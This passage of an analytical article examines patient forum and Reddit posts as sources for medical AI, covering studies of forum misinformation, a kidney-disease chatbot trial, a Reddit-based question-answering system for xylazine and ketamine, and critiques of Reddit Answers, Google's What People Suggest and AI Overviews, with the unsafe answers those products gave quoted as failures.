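| Kamiński and colleagues | All 3,550 replies | 4.4% harmful |
| Kamiński and colleagues | 159 answered threads that mentioned an alarm symptom | 26% had at least one harmful reply |
| Høj and colleagues | All 7,515 comments | 12% misleading |
| Høj and colleagues | 1,698 comments that encouraged a change in behaviour | 52% misleading |
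| Cole and colleagues | 79 assessments of whole threads | 14% inaccurate |
| Knoepke and colleagues | 82 pieces of medical advice | 24% inappropriate for most patients |
| Farrell | Advice on two parenting sites | 16% and 6% wholly or partly refuted |

Much of the variation comes from what the researchers divided by. Esquivel and colleagues included every message, even those that made no medical claim. In the Danish group, 77% of comments were neither useful nor misleading, so the share of misleading comments looks small until one sets the neutral ones aside. Among comments that encouraged people to do something differently, about half were misleading. (The paper gives 52%, though its breakdown by topic adds up to slightly less than half.)

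The researchers also defined bad information differently. Esquivel and colleagues did not count false claims phrased as opinions or questions. One general practitioner did the first screening and flagged 32 statements, and the other two reviewers confirmed 10 of them. The other two never saw any errors that the first reviewer missed. Høj and colleagues were much stricter and counted a comment as misleading if it contained a single unproven detail. Kamiński and colleagues counted a reply as harmful if it ignored an alarm symptom, such as blood in the stool, which is partly why harmful replies were so common in those threads.

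Some advice can't be judged simply as right or wrong. Farrell found no evidence either way for about a quarter of the advice on the parenting sites, much of it about natural remedies. Knoepke and colleagues put 20% of the defibrillator advice in a separate category because it lacked context. One member's remark about pacemaker settings, for example, might be right for some patients and wrong for others. They found that general advice, such as telling the surgeon about the device before an operation, tended to be sound. Specific advice about medicines, vitamins or the risks of a procedure was more often wrong, which is unfortunate because people often go to forums for specific advice.

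The quality of forum information also depends on the condition. The endocrinologist Ketan Dhatariya objected to the breast cancer findings in a letter, *Policing of information from internet breast cancer list* (2006). He pointed out that breast cancer is common and gets a lot of attention, whereas in his experience a great deal of ignorance remained about rarer conditions. Treadgold, Coulson and colleagues (2025), in *Quality and Misinformation About Health Conditions in Online Peer Support Groups*, reviewed 14 articles and found more evidence of poor information than of good, especially for long-term and life-threatening conditions. Kidney failure is both, so KidneyCafe's low score is not surprising. But 2.49 is an average quality rating, so it doesn't mean that half of the replies were wrong.

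Doctors also disagree with each other about forums. In one of the chickenpox threads, a parent was considering exposing a five-month-old to the disease to get it over with. One doctor gave the replies the worst possible score for accuracy, while another gave them the second-best score. Several replies had advised against the idea, and the parent concluded at the end that the best age to catch chickenpox was two to six. The replies may have looked much worse individually than as a conversation.

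A chatbot that retrieves forum posts usually stores each post as a separate passage, so it can retrieve a false claim without the correction that another member posted a few hours later. Keeping each thread together would help, although a long thread may have to be split. The low error rates for whole forums are also misleading because so much of a forum consists of thank-you messages and sympathy, while a patient who asks a chatbot what to do will get passages that contain advice. For that patient, the 52% from the Danish group is probably a better guide to the risk than the 12%.

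### The same guidelines, with and without the patient's limits

For the second phase, the Korean researchers built two chatbots on GPT-4o, which they preferred to Gemini because its answers were easier to read. The chatbots drew their answers from international kidney guidelines dated 2009 to 2024, a 2020 nutrition guideline, material from Korean medical bodies, and food nutrient data. Their corpus did not include posts from KidneyCafe, which had supplied the questions for choosing the model. The chatbots searched by vector and keyword, then reranked the results, much like the NICE system.

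One of the chatbots gave general advice for people with kidney disease. The other used the same guidelines plus the patient's laboratory results, medicines and other illnesses. The researchers collected some of this information when patients enrolled, and patients could add more by uploading lab reports and prescriptions, which the program converted into text. The program then checked the retrieved passages against safety rules for that patient before GPT-4o wrote an answer. The program asked for any essential values that were missing.

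The researchers illustrate the difference with the question "Can I eat bananas?" The general chatbot replied that bananas are high in potassium and that people with kidney disease should limit them. The personalised chatbot first asked for a recent potassium level. Given a value of 5.8 mEq/L, which is above the normal range, it advised against bananas and suggested portions of foods with less potassium. (Too much potassium in the blood can dangerously disturb the heart's rhythm.) Asked how much meat a patient could eat, the general chatbot gave a standard range for protein, while the personalised one calculated a daily amount in grams from the type of dialysis and the patient's level of albumin, a protein in the blood.

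Both banana answers may be faithful to the same guideline, but the second is more relevant to the person asking. The limits supply the kind of context that much of the advice on the defibrillator board lacked. But if the limits are based on a potassium result from two months ago, or on a digit that the program misread from an uploaded report, the patient would get a precise answer based on the wrong number.

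To test whether the limits helped, the researchers randomly assigned 45 patients from three hospitals to the personalised chatbot, the general chatbot or standard care with no chatbot. Forty-two completed the trial, 14 in each group. Two users of the personalised chatbot dropped out when they were hospitalised for unrelated reasons, and one user of the general chatbot lost interest. Patients with a chatbot did not know which kind they had.

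At the start and after four weeks, patients rated how much they needed information on three subjects, from 1 (none) to 5 (urgent).

| Need for information about | Personalised chatbot | General chatbot | Standard care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, at the start | 3.8 | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Medicines, after four weeks | 2.93 | 3.86 | 3.71 |
| Diet, at the start | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Diet, after four weeks | 2.93 | 3.86 | 3.57 |
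| Test results and symptoms, at the start | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Test results and symptoms, after four weeks | 3.43 | 3.93 | 3.71 |

After four weeks, users of the personalised chatbot reported significantly less need for information about medicines and diet than users of the general one. For both subjects, the two groups' averages differed by 0.86 of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = −0.86), which researchers usually call a large effect. With only 14 people in each group, though, the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.63, a very large effect, to −0.08, almost no effect. The groups did not differ significantly in their need for information about test results and symptoms.

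The results for medicines and diet shouldn't count as two separate confirmations, because their averages and standard deviations are identical to two decimal places in both chatbot groups. The researchers attribute this to patients' tendency to rate closely related subjects alike, which would explain similar figures but doesn't fully explain identical ones.

Neither chatbot did significantly better than standard care. Compared with no chatbot, the personalised one had an effect size of −0.64 for medicines and −0.54 for diet. Both effects favoured the chatbot, but in a trial of this size they could be due to chance. The researchers calculate that if the effects were really this large, the trial had only a 24% chance of detecting the one for medicines and a 19% chance of detecting the one for diet. They recommend a new trial with 50 to 55 patients in each group.

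The personalised chatbot beat the general one partly because the general chatbot's users reported a greater need for information at the end of the trial than at the start. The researchers suggest that general answers made patients aware of gaps in their knowledge without filling them. One man who asked the general chatbot 89 questions said he had to keep following up to get answers that fitted his situation. But the general chatbot's users did not differ significantly from patients with no chatbot, so the trial doesn't show that general advice increases the need for information.

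Chance differences at the start may also have contributed. Users of the general chatbot began with the lowest need for information about medicines and users of the personalised one with the highest, and unusually high or low scores tend to move back towards the average. Scores for diet fell by about 0.3 even in the group with no chatbot. But this tendency alone would only have brought the groups closer together, and users of the general chatbot ended with a higher need for information about medicines than users of the personalised one. The researchers also adjusted their tests for the starting scores.

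A lower score may not always be better. A patient who learns that phosphorus matters may want to know more about it, and one who receives a confident but wrong answer may feel no need to ask again. The trial found no significant differences in patients' knowledge of kidney disease, their confidence in managing it or how well they kept to their treatment, although four weeks may have been too short for these to change. Clinicians rated GPT-4o without guidelines, and the trial of the guideline chatbots relied on patients' own reports, so neither phase shows whether the guidelines made GPT-4o's answers more accurate or safer.

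Some patients personalised the general chatbot themselves. One woman told it that she was on dialysis before asking her questions and received answers that seemed tailored to her, but she would have preferred not to have to tell it. Many current chatbots can store such details between conversations, which might narrow the gap between the two designs. Memory alone, however, would not make a chatbot refuse to answer when it lacks a patient's potassium level.

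Patients' questions during the trial resembled those on KidneyCafe. Diet was the most common subject, with 205 of 691 questions. Use fell from 276 questions in the first week to 107 in the fourth, even though the researchers had encouraged everyone to ask at least three a week. Patients newer to dialysis used the chatbots most. Nine of the ten who had been on dialysis for three years or less were among the heavier users, compared with five of the other 18.

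Some of the more experienced patients were disappointed to be told what they already knew. One man who had been on dialysis for at least five years liked being told exactly what not to eat, but said he still hadn't got his diet under control. Other patients' posts might have shown him how people manage to live with the restrictions, but neither chatbot had any.

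## Reddit posts as the source on drugs that guidelines barely cover

Patient posts are most useful where official documents contain little for a chatbot to retrieve. Xylazine is an animal sedative that drug dealers in the US mix into fentanyl, a powerful opioid. For *Characterization of Reddit Posts About Xylazine-Associated Wounds* (2025), Spadaro, Hairston and colleagues read 286 Reddit posts that a program had selected by keyword. Some people wrote that sniffing or smoking the drug caused sores in the nose and mouth, a problem that appeared on Reddit before the medical literature. Others wrote that rehab clinics turned people away because of open wounds. The CDC, the US public health agency, warns of infected wounds and severe withdrawal on its page *Xylazine* but mentions neither of these problems there.

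Posts can also give early warning about prescription drugs. *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box Warnings, Labeling Changes, or Withdrawals* (2021), a review of 14 studies, reports warning signs on social media from three months to nine years before regulators acted. But studies that start from drugs regulators later acted on can't show how often posts would raise a false alarm. WEB-RADR, a large project, advised against putting broad statistical searches of social media ahead of other safety work, but saw value in neglected areas such as drugs taken during pregnancy. Golder, O'Connor and colleagues object in *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (2024) that WEB-RADR found side effects mainly by matching strings of text, a crude method even at the time.

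### From 50 posts to one answer

*Two-Layer Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Low-Resource Medical Question Answering* (Das, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers clinicians' questions about emerging drugs using only Reddit posts. The researchers searched about 2.5 billion posts, up to the end of 2023, and extracted 177,684 that mentioned xylazine and 7,699 that mentioned ketamine, an anaesthetic that people also take recreationally or for depression. They don't explain why xylazine, the less familiar drug, has 23 times as many posts. They then wrote 20 questions based on clinicians' interests, such as "What is xylazine withdrawal like?"

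For each question, a search program ranks the posts with a version of BM25, the keyword formula that the NICE system also used, and keeps the top 50. Fifty posts may be too much text for a small language model to process at once, so the system summarises them in two layers:

1. The model receives the question and one post, or one segment of a long post. It writes a short summary of anything in the text that answers the question, or states that there is no answer.
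2. The model receives the question again with all the short summaries, except those that found no answer, and combines them into a final answer.

The search keeps only 50 posts, so it affects rare reports the most. It also favours posts that share words with the question, so it may miss people who describe their own symptoms without writing "side effects" and instead pick up pasted research abstracts, which often use the phrase. This may be why the answer on ketamine's side effects, in the appendix to the 2024 preprint by Das and colleagues, mentions only bladder problems and increased aggression in mice. When the researchers asked "What are k cramps like?", the same system described burning stomach pain so bad that people wanted to rip their organs out. A clinician who had never heard of k cramps would not have learned about them from the answer to the general question.

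Once the search retrieves a rare report, the first layer preserves it, because the model summarises each post separately and forty similar posts can't displace it. In one summary, xylazine gave somebody a runny nose that left "hard white spots on clothing". The second layer keeps this detail, but the final answer puts it in the same long list as coma and reduced breathing, with no indication of how many people reported each.

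The second layer handles some contradictions well. When asked about the "k hole", the state that a large dose of ketamine can cause, the system reported that many users found it otherworldly and some found it dull. But when asked whether ketamine causes cramps, it called the summaries "inconclusive" because some said it did and others didn't mention them. A post that doesn't mention cramps is not evidence against them. The system should have dropped those summaries before the second layer, but some evidently got through.

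Das and colleagues did not test how their system handles jokes. The model in the first layer receives the wording of the post but not necessarily the rest of the thread, which may make the sarcasm obvious. If it interprets a joke literally, the second layer receives a serious statement about a symptom, with no sign that the poster was joking.

Summaries can also lose the order of events. "I took ketamine and got cramps" and "I had cramps, so I took ketamine" may both be summarized as a report of ketamine and cramps. Clark and Joshi (2026), in *AI-Driven Reconstruction of Online Health Narratives Using Agent-Action-Outcome Modeling*, tried to preserve that order by extracting who did what, and with what result, from Reddit health threads. Their program was good at finding the actions but poor at classifying tone, and its rules for spotting stories in which the outcome led to the action were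 right only 28% of the time. They used small, older language models for much of this, and current models would probably do better.

Finally, not all Reddit posts describe personal experience. Spadaro and colleagues found that 70 of their 286 posts were not about xylazine and another 37 were about its use in animals. When asked whether ketamine works for depression, the two-layer system answered that it "has been proven effective". The sources in its answer included a doctor at a spine institute in Florida and a company described as "a leading mental health provider". There is good evidence for ketamine, but a company's description of its own treatment is not part of that evidence, and it is not a patient's experience either.

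### How the experts rated the answers

Das and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Nous-Hermes-2-7B-DPO in this system. Nous-Hermes is a small open model, used here in a compressed form that runs on a personal computer, which would suit a clinic with little money or computing power. Twenty-one experts with at least a master's degree in medicine, public health, informatics or a related field made 76 evaluations without knowing which model had written the answer.

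| Quality | Scale | Median, both models |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the important information | 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Relevance to the question | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| Suitable length | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| Information not in the original text | 0 (no) or 1 (yes) | 0 |

These are the best possible medians, but the experts were probably not independent. There were 21 experts, and the paper credits 21 of its 22 authors with work on the evaluation. The experts also seem to have judged each final answer against the first-layer summaries rather than the posts. If so, they could not have noticed when the model misread a post in the first layer.

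The smaller model may even have been more faithful. The paper reports no significant difference on any of the five scales, but on the scale for information not in the original text, it gives a P value of .01 in the abstract and .10 in the results. The other published figures show which is right. The researchers used the Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every rating of one model with every rating of the other and counts the pairs in which the first model's rating is higher, plus half of the ties. The 37 ratings of one model and 39 of the other make 1,443 pairs, and the published count is 859.

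For a yes-or-no rating, only one result gives that count. The experts must have flagged added information in 8 of the 37 ratings and 1 of the 39:

8 × 38 + ½ × (8 × 1 + 29 × 38) = 304 + 555 = 859

If the two models were equally faithful, a gap this large would occur only about 1% of the time, so the abstract's P value appears to be correct and the difference is significant. The order of the paper's other figures suggests that GPT-4 received the eight flags. Its answers were more than twice as long (a median of about 142 tokens versus 61), which gave it more room to add things. Some of what it added may still have been accurate.

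GPT-4's answers were also harder to read, requiring about 17 years of schooling by one readability formula, compared with 12 for the smaller model's. Small models have improved a great deal since then, so a clinic could probably run a much better version of this system today.

The main limitation of the evaluation is that none of the five scales measured accuracy or safety, and a better model would not change that. Das and colleagues acknowledge that posts may contain misinformation, but argue that summarising it faithfully is valuable for transparency. That is reasonable for questions about what people on Reddit say about xylazine, and the ratings are evidence that the system can answer such questions, at least for two drugs. But many of the 20 questions, such as "What are the side effects of xylazine?", are about the drug itself.

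### Why counts of posts are not rates

Even a perfect summary of every post could not show how common a side effect is, because people choose whether to post. Suppose a new drug gives many people a dry mouth, which few of them mention online. A few people lose hair, and they are much more likely to post about it.

| Symptom | People who have it | Share of them who post | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
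| Dry mouth | 2,000 (20%) | 1% | 20 |
| Hair loss | 200 (2%) | 30% | 60 |

Hair loss gets three times as many posts as dry mouth, although dry mouth is ten times as common. Estimating the rate of hair loss from its 60 posts requires knowing what share of the people affected posted about it. If 3% of them had posted instead of 30%, the same 60 posts would mean that 2,000 people had lost hair instead of 200.

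The posts also can't show that the drug caused the hair loss. Suppose 2% of similar people who don't take the drug lose hair over the same period. Then the drug may have caused none of the 200 cases, even if all 60 people who posted told the truth. Researchers need a comparison group to find out, and a forum doesn't provide one. "Users report hair loss and dry mouth" would be a faithful summary even if the drug caused neither problem.

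Real counts have the same limitations. In *Self-Reported Side Effects of Semaglutide and Tirzepatide in Online Communities*, Sehgal, Tronieri and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyse 410,198 Reddit posts about these two drugs for diabetes and weight loss. They identified 67,008 people who said they took one of the drugs, of whom 29,172 mentioned a side effect. Of those who mentioned a side effect, 36.9% reported nausea. That is 16% of all the users, but neither figure is the rate of nausea among patients. Sehgal said in CP24's *Study flags unreported GLP-1 side effects in analysis of social media posts* (2026) that "we're getting both extremes on Reddit", because people who find the drug merely "OK" may not post.

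The findings were still useful as early signals. Nearly 4% of the people with side effects reported reproductive symptoms, such as bleeding between periods, that earlier studies of these drugs had not reported. Weight loss itself can disrupt periods, so Sehgal and colleagues don't conclude that the drugs caused these symptoms. They recommend that future trials ask about menstrual changes and test whether they are more common with the drugs than with a placebo.

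With an unapproved drug, even the identity of the substance is uncertain. In *Self-Reported Side Effects Among Reddit Users Taking Unapproved Retatrutide* (2026), the same team identified 13,589 people who said they were taking an experimental weight-loss drug with no official label or prescribing guideline. The most common complaint was increased appetite, although the drug is meant to reduce it, according to InternetUA's *Побічні симптоми* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study. The researchers had excluded expected effects, such as reduced appetite, before counting. They also could not verify what people had bought, so some of those who reported increased appetite may have been injecting something else.

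Trends over time are not much easier to interpret. Tianeptine is an antidepressant in some countries, and US convenience stores sell it as "gas station heroin". Penn LDI's *Reddit Could Be an Early Warning System for Drug Harms* (2026) reports that posts mentioning it rose from 1,555 in 2022 to 2,358 in 2023. More people may have been taking the drug, or more may have heard about it in the news. Either would be a reason for a poison centre to check its own records, but the 52% rise doesn't measure how much use grew.

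### The same answer for a doctor and a bystander

A toxicologist who reads that xylazine users get sores in the nose can start examining patients' noses, and loses only a little time if the reports are wrong. Doctors and researchers can also compare the answer with hospital records or laboratory tests. The system would be more useful to them if it gave the number of posts behind each claim, with their dates and links. It would still be limited to drugs that someone already knows to ask about. *Curation and Extraction of Drug-Related Entities from Reddit Platform* (2026) describes REDOSE, a dataset that should help models detect new substances in posts.

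Someone who wants to know what to do, though, might misread the system's answers. Its answer on xylazine withdrawal states that methadone does not stop the symptoms. A doctor might take this as a hint that some patients need another treatment as well, but a patient might take it as a reason to stop methadone, which treats opioid dependence, and go back to fentanyl.

The answer about naloxone, the drug that reverses opioid overdoses, could be even more dangerous. When asked whether naloxone works for a xylazine overdose, the system replied that it is "ineffective" because xylazine is not an opioid. This answer is relevant, probably faithful to the posts, and correct about xylazine alone. A toxicologist would know that people who overdose on xylazine have usually taken fentanyl too, but a bystander who doesn't know this may withhold naloxone from someone who is dying from the fentanyl.

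Kavita Babu, an emergency medicine professor, warned about this misunderstanding before the researchers collected their posts. In Salon's *How Narcan can saves lives and xylazine can lead to overdose risk* (2023), she wrote that growing awareness of xylazine had contributed to a "myth" of naloxone-resistant overdoses. The CDC advises giving naloxone in any suspected overdose, because it does no harm if no opioids are involved, and then calling 911 and giving rescue breaths.

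Das and colleagues designed their system for clinicians, but anyone can now get AI summaries of Reddit posts from Reddit's own product, Reddit Answers. The official advice on the bystander's question was short, clear and already online, but the two-layer system could search only Reddit.

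## Reddit Answers, Google's What People Suggest and AI Overviews

Reddit Answers takes a question, finds Reddit posts about it and summarises them, with quotations and links. In October 2025, Reddit's mobile app was also showing these summaries as "Related Answers" beneath ordinary posts, whose writers had not asked for them. A healthcare worker found one beneath a post they had written in r/FamilyMedicine, a Reddit forum about family doctors' work. The summary, titled "Approaches to pain management without opioids", suggested kratom.

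Kratom is a herbal extract that some US states ban. According to 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin*, the US drug regulator warns of liver damage, seizures and addiction, and the Mayo Clinic calls kratom "unsafe and ineffective". The suggestion was worse because it appeared under a title about pain relief without opioids. Kratom's main active compounds act on the same receptors as opioids, and regular users can become dependent on it. Some people who want pain relief without opioids have been addicted to them, and kratom is a particularly bad choice for these people.

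Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025) quotes the healthcare worker, who said the first post cited in the answer urged people to stop their prescribed medicines and take high doses of kratom. The worker then asked Reddit Answers about the medical uses of heroin. One answer warned about addiction and linked to crisis services, while another drew on a post by someone who said heroin had saved their life. Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* reports that Reddit Answers also mixed correct steps for treating fever in newborns with potentially dangerous ones. A newborn with a fever needs a doctor urgently, and a worried parent can't be expected to tell which steps are correct.

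Several headlines said that Reddit's AI had suggested heroin, but its reply, as quoted in Futurism's *Reddit’s AI Suggests That People Suffering Chronic Pain Try Opioids*, was less direct. It stated that heroin and other strong narcotics "are sometimes used in pain management" under strict regulations. It then quoted one user, "Heroin, ironically, has saved my life in those instances," and also reported that the user had become addicted.

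The worker had asked about heroin, so Reddit Answers did not bring it up unprompted, but its answer was still poor. The first sentence was wrong for an American reader, because US law recognises no medical use for heroin. (Doctors in the UK sometimes prescribe it for severe pain, under the name diamorphine.) The quotation is a different problem, because it may well have been accurate.

### How an accurate quotation becomes unsafe advice

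Even if the Reddit user wrote exactly those words and meant them, they were part of a personal story. The healthcare worker had asked whether there was a medical reason to use heroin, and as an answer to that question, the same sentence looks like a reason.

The quotation also lost its context. "Those instances" must refer to something earlier in the post, perhaps a particular kind of pain or a time when the writer could get no other treatment, but a reader of the answer can't tell which. The reader also wouldn't see any objections from other members in the replies.

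Survivorship bias makes the story even more misleading. Some people who replace their prescribed medicine with heroin die of an overdose, so only the survivors can post that it saved their life. Even if every post were honest, together they would make heroin look safer than it is.

Finally, "Related Answers" put such posts in a place where people expect professional advice. The healthcare worker warned that readers could easily think r/FamilyMedicine endorsed the answers. Its moderators put a warning at the top of the subreddit saying "We do NOT and CANNOT endorse Reddit Answers at this time".

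A faithfulness test would miss all of this, and might even score the answer higher for mentioning the addiction. A reviewer can find the danger only by considering what a person in pain might do after reading the answer. Clinicians rated the original KidneyCafe forum replies low for safety, and copying such replies accurately into an answer would not make them safer.

The two answers about heroin also show why one test per question is not enough. If the worker had stopped after the answer with the crisis services, Reddit Answers would have looked fairly responsible.

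A current model would probably recognise that a post telling people to stop their medicines is dangerous, and leave it out or add a warning. It would also be less likely to file kratom under "without opioids". But even with a better model, a product that summarises posts has no professional source to cite for the warning, and the problem of selection remains because it is in the posts themselves. Posts are still the best source for some questions, such as how people got through the first week after coming off opioids, but for the question about heroin, the post added nothing the person asking needed.

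### What Reddit changed

After 404 Media asked about the answers, a Reddit spokesperson said the company had released an update that would stop "Related Answers" on sensitive topics from appearing on individual post pages. A Reddit employee also told moderators that the company had changed where Answers appears and would "continue to tweak".

The statement Futurism quotes about the update covers summaries that appear beneath posts, which is how the kratom answer reached the healthcare worker. It doesn't mention answers to direct questions, such as the heroin answer. Futurism described the update more broadly, as stopping the AI from weighing in on controversial topics.

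Reddit Answers already left out private, quarantined and adult communities, as well as some mature topics. These filters depend on where somebody posted and what the subject was. The kratom post was dangerous because of what it told people to do, and blocking all posts about kratom would also remove any that describe a bad experience with it and warn others against it.

The healthcare worker wanted moderators of medical subreddits to be able to opt out of having Reddit's generated answers on their pages. Moderators, who were responsible for everything else on those pages, had no way to do this, and Engadget saw no sign that Reddit planned to provide one. An opt-out would have kept subreddits from appearing to endorse the answers, but Reddit Answers could still have used the same posts when someone asked it directly. Moderators also can't delete posts in other subreddits.

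The incident did not change Reddit's plans much. Soon afterwards, Reddit (2025) promoted Answers to investors as a source of "curated, community-powered insights". In February 2026, an investor summary by MarketBeat (2026) put Answers at about 15 million queries and listed "unified search" among Reddit's priorities for the year. If that means combining Answers with ordinary search, more people will see summaries when they only wanted to find a thread.

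### What People Suggest

Google had launched a similar search feature, What People Suggest, for mobile users in the US in March 2025. It used AI to sort online discussions into themes, with links to the originals. The discussions came from platforms such as Reddit, Quora and X, according to TechSpot. Google's *6 health AI updates we shared at The Check Up* says that people come to Search for reliable information from experts but "also value hearing from others who have similar experiences". It gives the example of a person with arthritis who wants to know how others with the condition exercise.

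The example was well chosen because people with arthritis know which exercises they can manage with sore hands and which they gave up after a week, and guidelines rarely go into that much detail. The label also showed readers that the suggestions came from other people. In this respect, What People Suggest was closer to keeping its sources separate than to pooling them.

Sorting posts into themes still loses information. Suppose ten people write that swimming helped. Six have worn cartilage in one knee, and four have rheumatoid arthritis that was already controlled by drugs. "Swimming helps" is a fair summary of all ten posts, but a reader whose rheumatoid arthritis is flaring up can't tell that none of the ten was in that situation without opening the links. The name What People Suggest could also mislead, because people who describe what they did are not necessarily suggesting that anyone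 else do it.

Google later removed the feature. The Guardian first reported the removal on 16 March 2026, citing three people familiar with the decision, according to an excerpt in KFF Health News' *Google Quietly Nixes AI Search Feature That Gave Health Tips From Strangers*. Google confirmed this through a spokesperson, who said that the removal had happened months earlier as part of a "broader simplification" of the search page and had nothing to do with the feature's quality or safety.

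When the Guardian asked where Google had announced this, the spokesperson pointed to a November blog post, *Here's an update on our efforts to simplify the search results page* (2025). The post states that Google was starting to phase out features that few people used and that added little, but it doesn't name What People Suggest or any other feature. Google gave Search Engine Roundtable some examples, reported in *Google Drops Support For More Structured Data Types & Search Features* (2025), including a box for the day's Google Doodle and the status of local bike-share stations.

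Android Authority's *Google is finally killing its search tool* called Google's explanation "a little too convenient", since AI health advice was attracting more scrutiny and Google had recently withdrawn some AI summaries about liver tests. The headline of eWeek's *Google Kills AI Health Feature After Safety Backlash* (2026) implies that the backlash led to the removal, but the article reports Google's denial.

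The timing is only weak evidence that Google removed What People Suggest over safety concerns. Google withdrew the liver summaries in January 2026, so if What People Suggest disappeared in the November clear-out, the January controversy can't have been the reason. Google's "months ago" is too vague to show which came first. But a company has reason to deny that it removed a health feature for being unsafe. Both explanations could also be true, since a little-used feature that could embarrass the company is easy to cut. Google's motive remains unknown, and the removal isn't evidence of whether the feature's summaries were accurate.

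The coverage also included a misleading quotation. TechSpot and the Guardian both wrote that Google had said What People Suggest showed "the potential of AI to transform health outcomes across the globe". Google wrote those words about six announcements taken together. The others included a watch that detects when its wearer's pulse stops and a tool to help doctors choose treatments for children with cancer.

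Outsiders can no longer test What People Suggest. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) describes this as part of a wider problem: when AI guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the platform, the harm cannot be reported through any channel, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. The absence of known injuries is therefore only weak evidence that the feature was safe.

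### AI Overviews and the January errors

Google still runs AI Overviews, its main AI health product, which shows summaries above the ordinary search results, with links to sources. A single summary can draw on a hospital page, a news article and a video by somebody with no medical training. When Google launched What People Suggest, it promised that AI Overviews would meet "a high bar for clinical factuality".

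In January 2026, the Guardian reported that several AI Overviews gave misleading health information. One advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which specialists said was the opposite of what patients need because it could leave them too weak for treatment. Others, about liver blood tests and tests for women's cancers, could lead people with serious disease to think they were healthy. Google replied that many of the examples lacked context and that the vast majority of AI Overviews were accurate, but it removed some of the overviews the Guardian had reported.

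These errors may have nothing to do with patient posts. Many reputable pages about heart disease and weight advise cutting down on fat, and a summary could have applied that advice to the wrong illness. Journalists and charities found these examples by looking for bad answers, so estimating how common errors are would require a systematic sample.

### Two audits of health searches

Sünkler, Lewandowski and colleagues (2026), in *Information diversity and authority shifts in Google's AI overviews*, built a browser extension to record what Google showed for 900 health queries in the US. AI answers appeared for 87.7% of the queries, and their sources overlapped with the ordinary search results by only 46.2%. The ordinary results favoured clinical authorities, while the AI answers gave more prominence to videos and other user-uploaded material, with YouTube their second-most-cited source. The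 researchers consider this shift a risk to public health, given how much people trust AI answers. Their figures do not show how many of the answers were wrong.

In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy to compare AI Overviews with featured snippets, an older Google feature that displays a passage from a single web page. Both were highly relevant to the queries, but when they appeared on the same results page, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases.

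If two answers flatly contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. But answers may also differ because they address slightly different versions of the question, so the 33% isn't an error rate. Still, a parent who reads both answers will often be unsure which to follow, and one who reads only the first won't know that they disagree.

Medical safeguards, such as advice to see a doctor, appeared in 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of featured snippets. Many questions about babies don't need a safeguard, so an AI Overview without one isn't necessarily unsafe. Featured snippets copy their text directly from a web page, but they can still omit a warning that appears further down the page.

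Neither audit shows that patient posts were responsible. In the baby care audit, health and wellness websites were the main sources for both features.

### YouTube's share in Germany

A larger count comes from SE Ranking, a company that sells tools for improving and tracking how websites appear in search results and AI answers. *Health-related AI Overviews turn to YouTube 2–3x more than trusted medical sites* (Deda, 2026) covers 50,807 German health queries that the company ran from Berlin in December 2025. The article advertises the company's tools, and website owners worried about AI Overviews are potential customers, but it includes enough of the raw numbers for readers to check some of its claims.

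| Most-cited sites | What they are | Citations | Share of all 465,823 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Video platform | 20,621 | 4.43% |
| ndr.de | Public broadcaster | 14,158 | 3.04% |
| msdmanuals.com | Medical reference | 9,711 | 2.08% |
| netdoktor.de | Health portal with doctors' reviews | 7,519 | 1.61% |
| praktischarzt.de | Job site for doctors, with health articles | 7,145 | 1.53% |

According to Deda, AI Overviews cited YouTube 3.5 times as often as netdoktor.de, but the counts in the table give a ratio of 2.7. YouTube received 20,621 citations, or 4.43% of the total. Because there were about nine citations for every query, YouTube could have appeared in as many as 41% of the answers. The proportion would be lower if some answers cited more than one video.

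SE Ranking's comparison also understates how much YouTube people see in ordinary search. YouTube ranked first among the AI citations and eleventh in the ordinary results, with 5,464 appearances. But SE Ranking counted only the regular links in the ordinary results, and Google often shows YouTube videos in a separate part of the page.

Hospitals and doctors post on YouTube alongside patients, influencers and people selling supplements, so it isn't a patient forum either. Of the 25 videos that AI Overviews cited most, 24 came from medical channels, and 21 included a clear statement that a licensed or trusted source had made them. But those 25 made up less than 1% of the YouTube links. The most popular health videos may come disproportionately from hospitals with large audiences, so the rest could be considerably worse. A random sample of the cited videos would have been more informative than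 the top 25.

SE Ranking also sorted every citation by the type of organisation behind it and classed 65.55% as less reliable. This category is very broad. It appears to include the public broadcaster NDR, whose health information the article calls reliable, and it may include hospitals' YouTube videos. SE Ranking rated seven of the ten most-cited sites, including two health insurers and a heart charity, "high" or "very high" for trustworthiness. None of the ten is a patient forum.

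The figures for official sources are also hard to interpret. The article states that German government health institutions received 0.39% of citations, or about 1,800. But it also describes gesundheitsinformation.de as the government's health portal, and its other figures imply that this site alone received about 5,800. SE Ranking must have put the site in a different category, probably the one for trusted information providers. The share of citations that went to official health advice is therefore several times higher than 0.39%.

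The ChatGPT answers that Jacques and colleagues examined seem to have had better sources, with 75.7% from institutions compared with 34.45% in SE Ranking's more reliable group. Without encyclopedias and news outlets, ChatGPT's figure falls to 64.2%, which is still much higher. Some of the remaining gap may come from the method, since the questions were in English and the prompt asked for sources. Jacques and colleagues sorted every source into eight categories, none of which is for forums or video platforms. ChatGPT therefore seems to have relied very little on patient posts, at least when asked for sources.

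### From citations to errors

Even if every cited source were categorized correctly, the categories would not show how many answers were wrong. An AI Overview might cite a patient's video only for the taste of a laxative and take the dose from a hospital. Another might cite nine excellent pages but misstate the one that matters, which would be more dangerous despite the better sources.

To measure errors, clinicians would have to check each claim in a random sample of answers and trace the false ones to their sources. Sometimes the source would contain the same mistake, and Google would need to choose better sources. In other cases the source would be right and the summary wrong, and better models should be able to reduce these errors.

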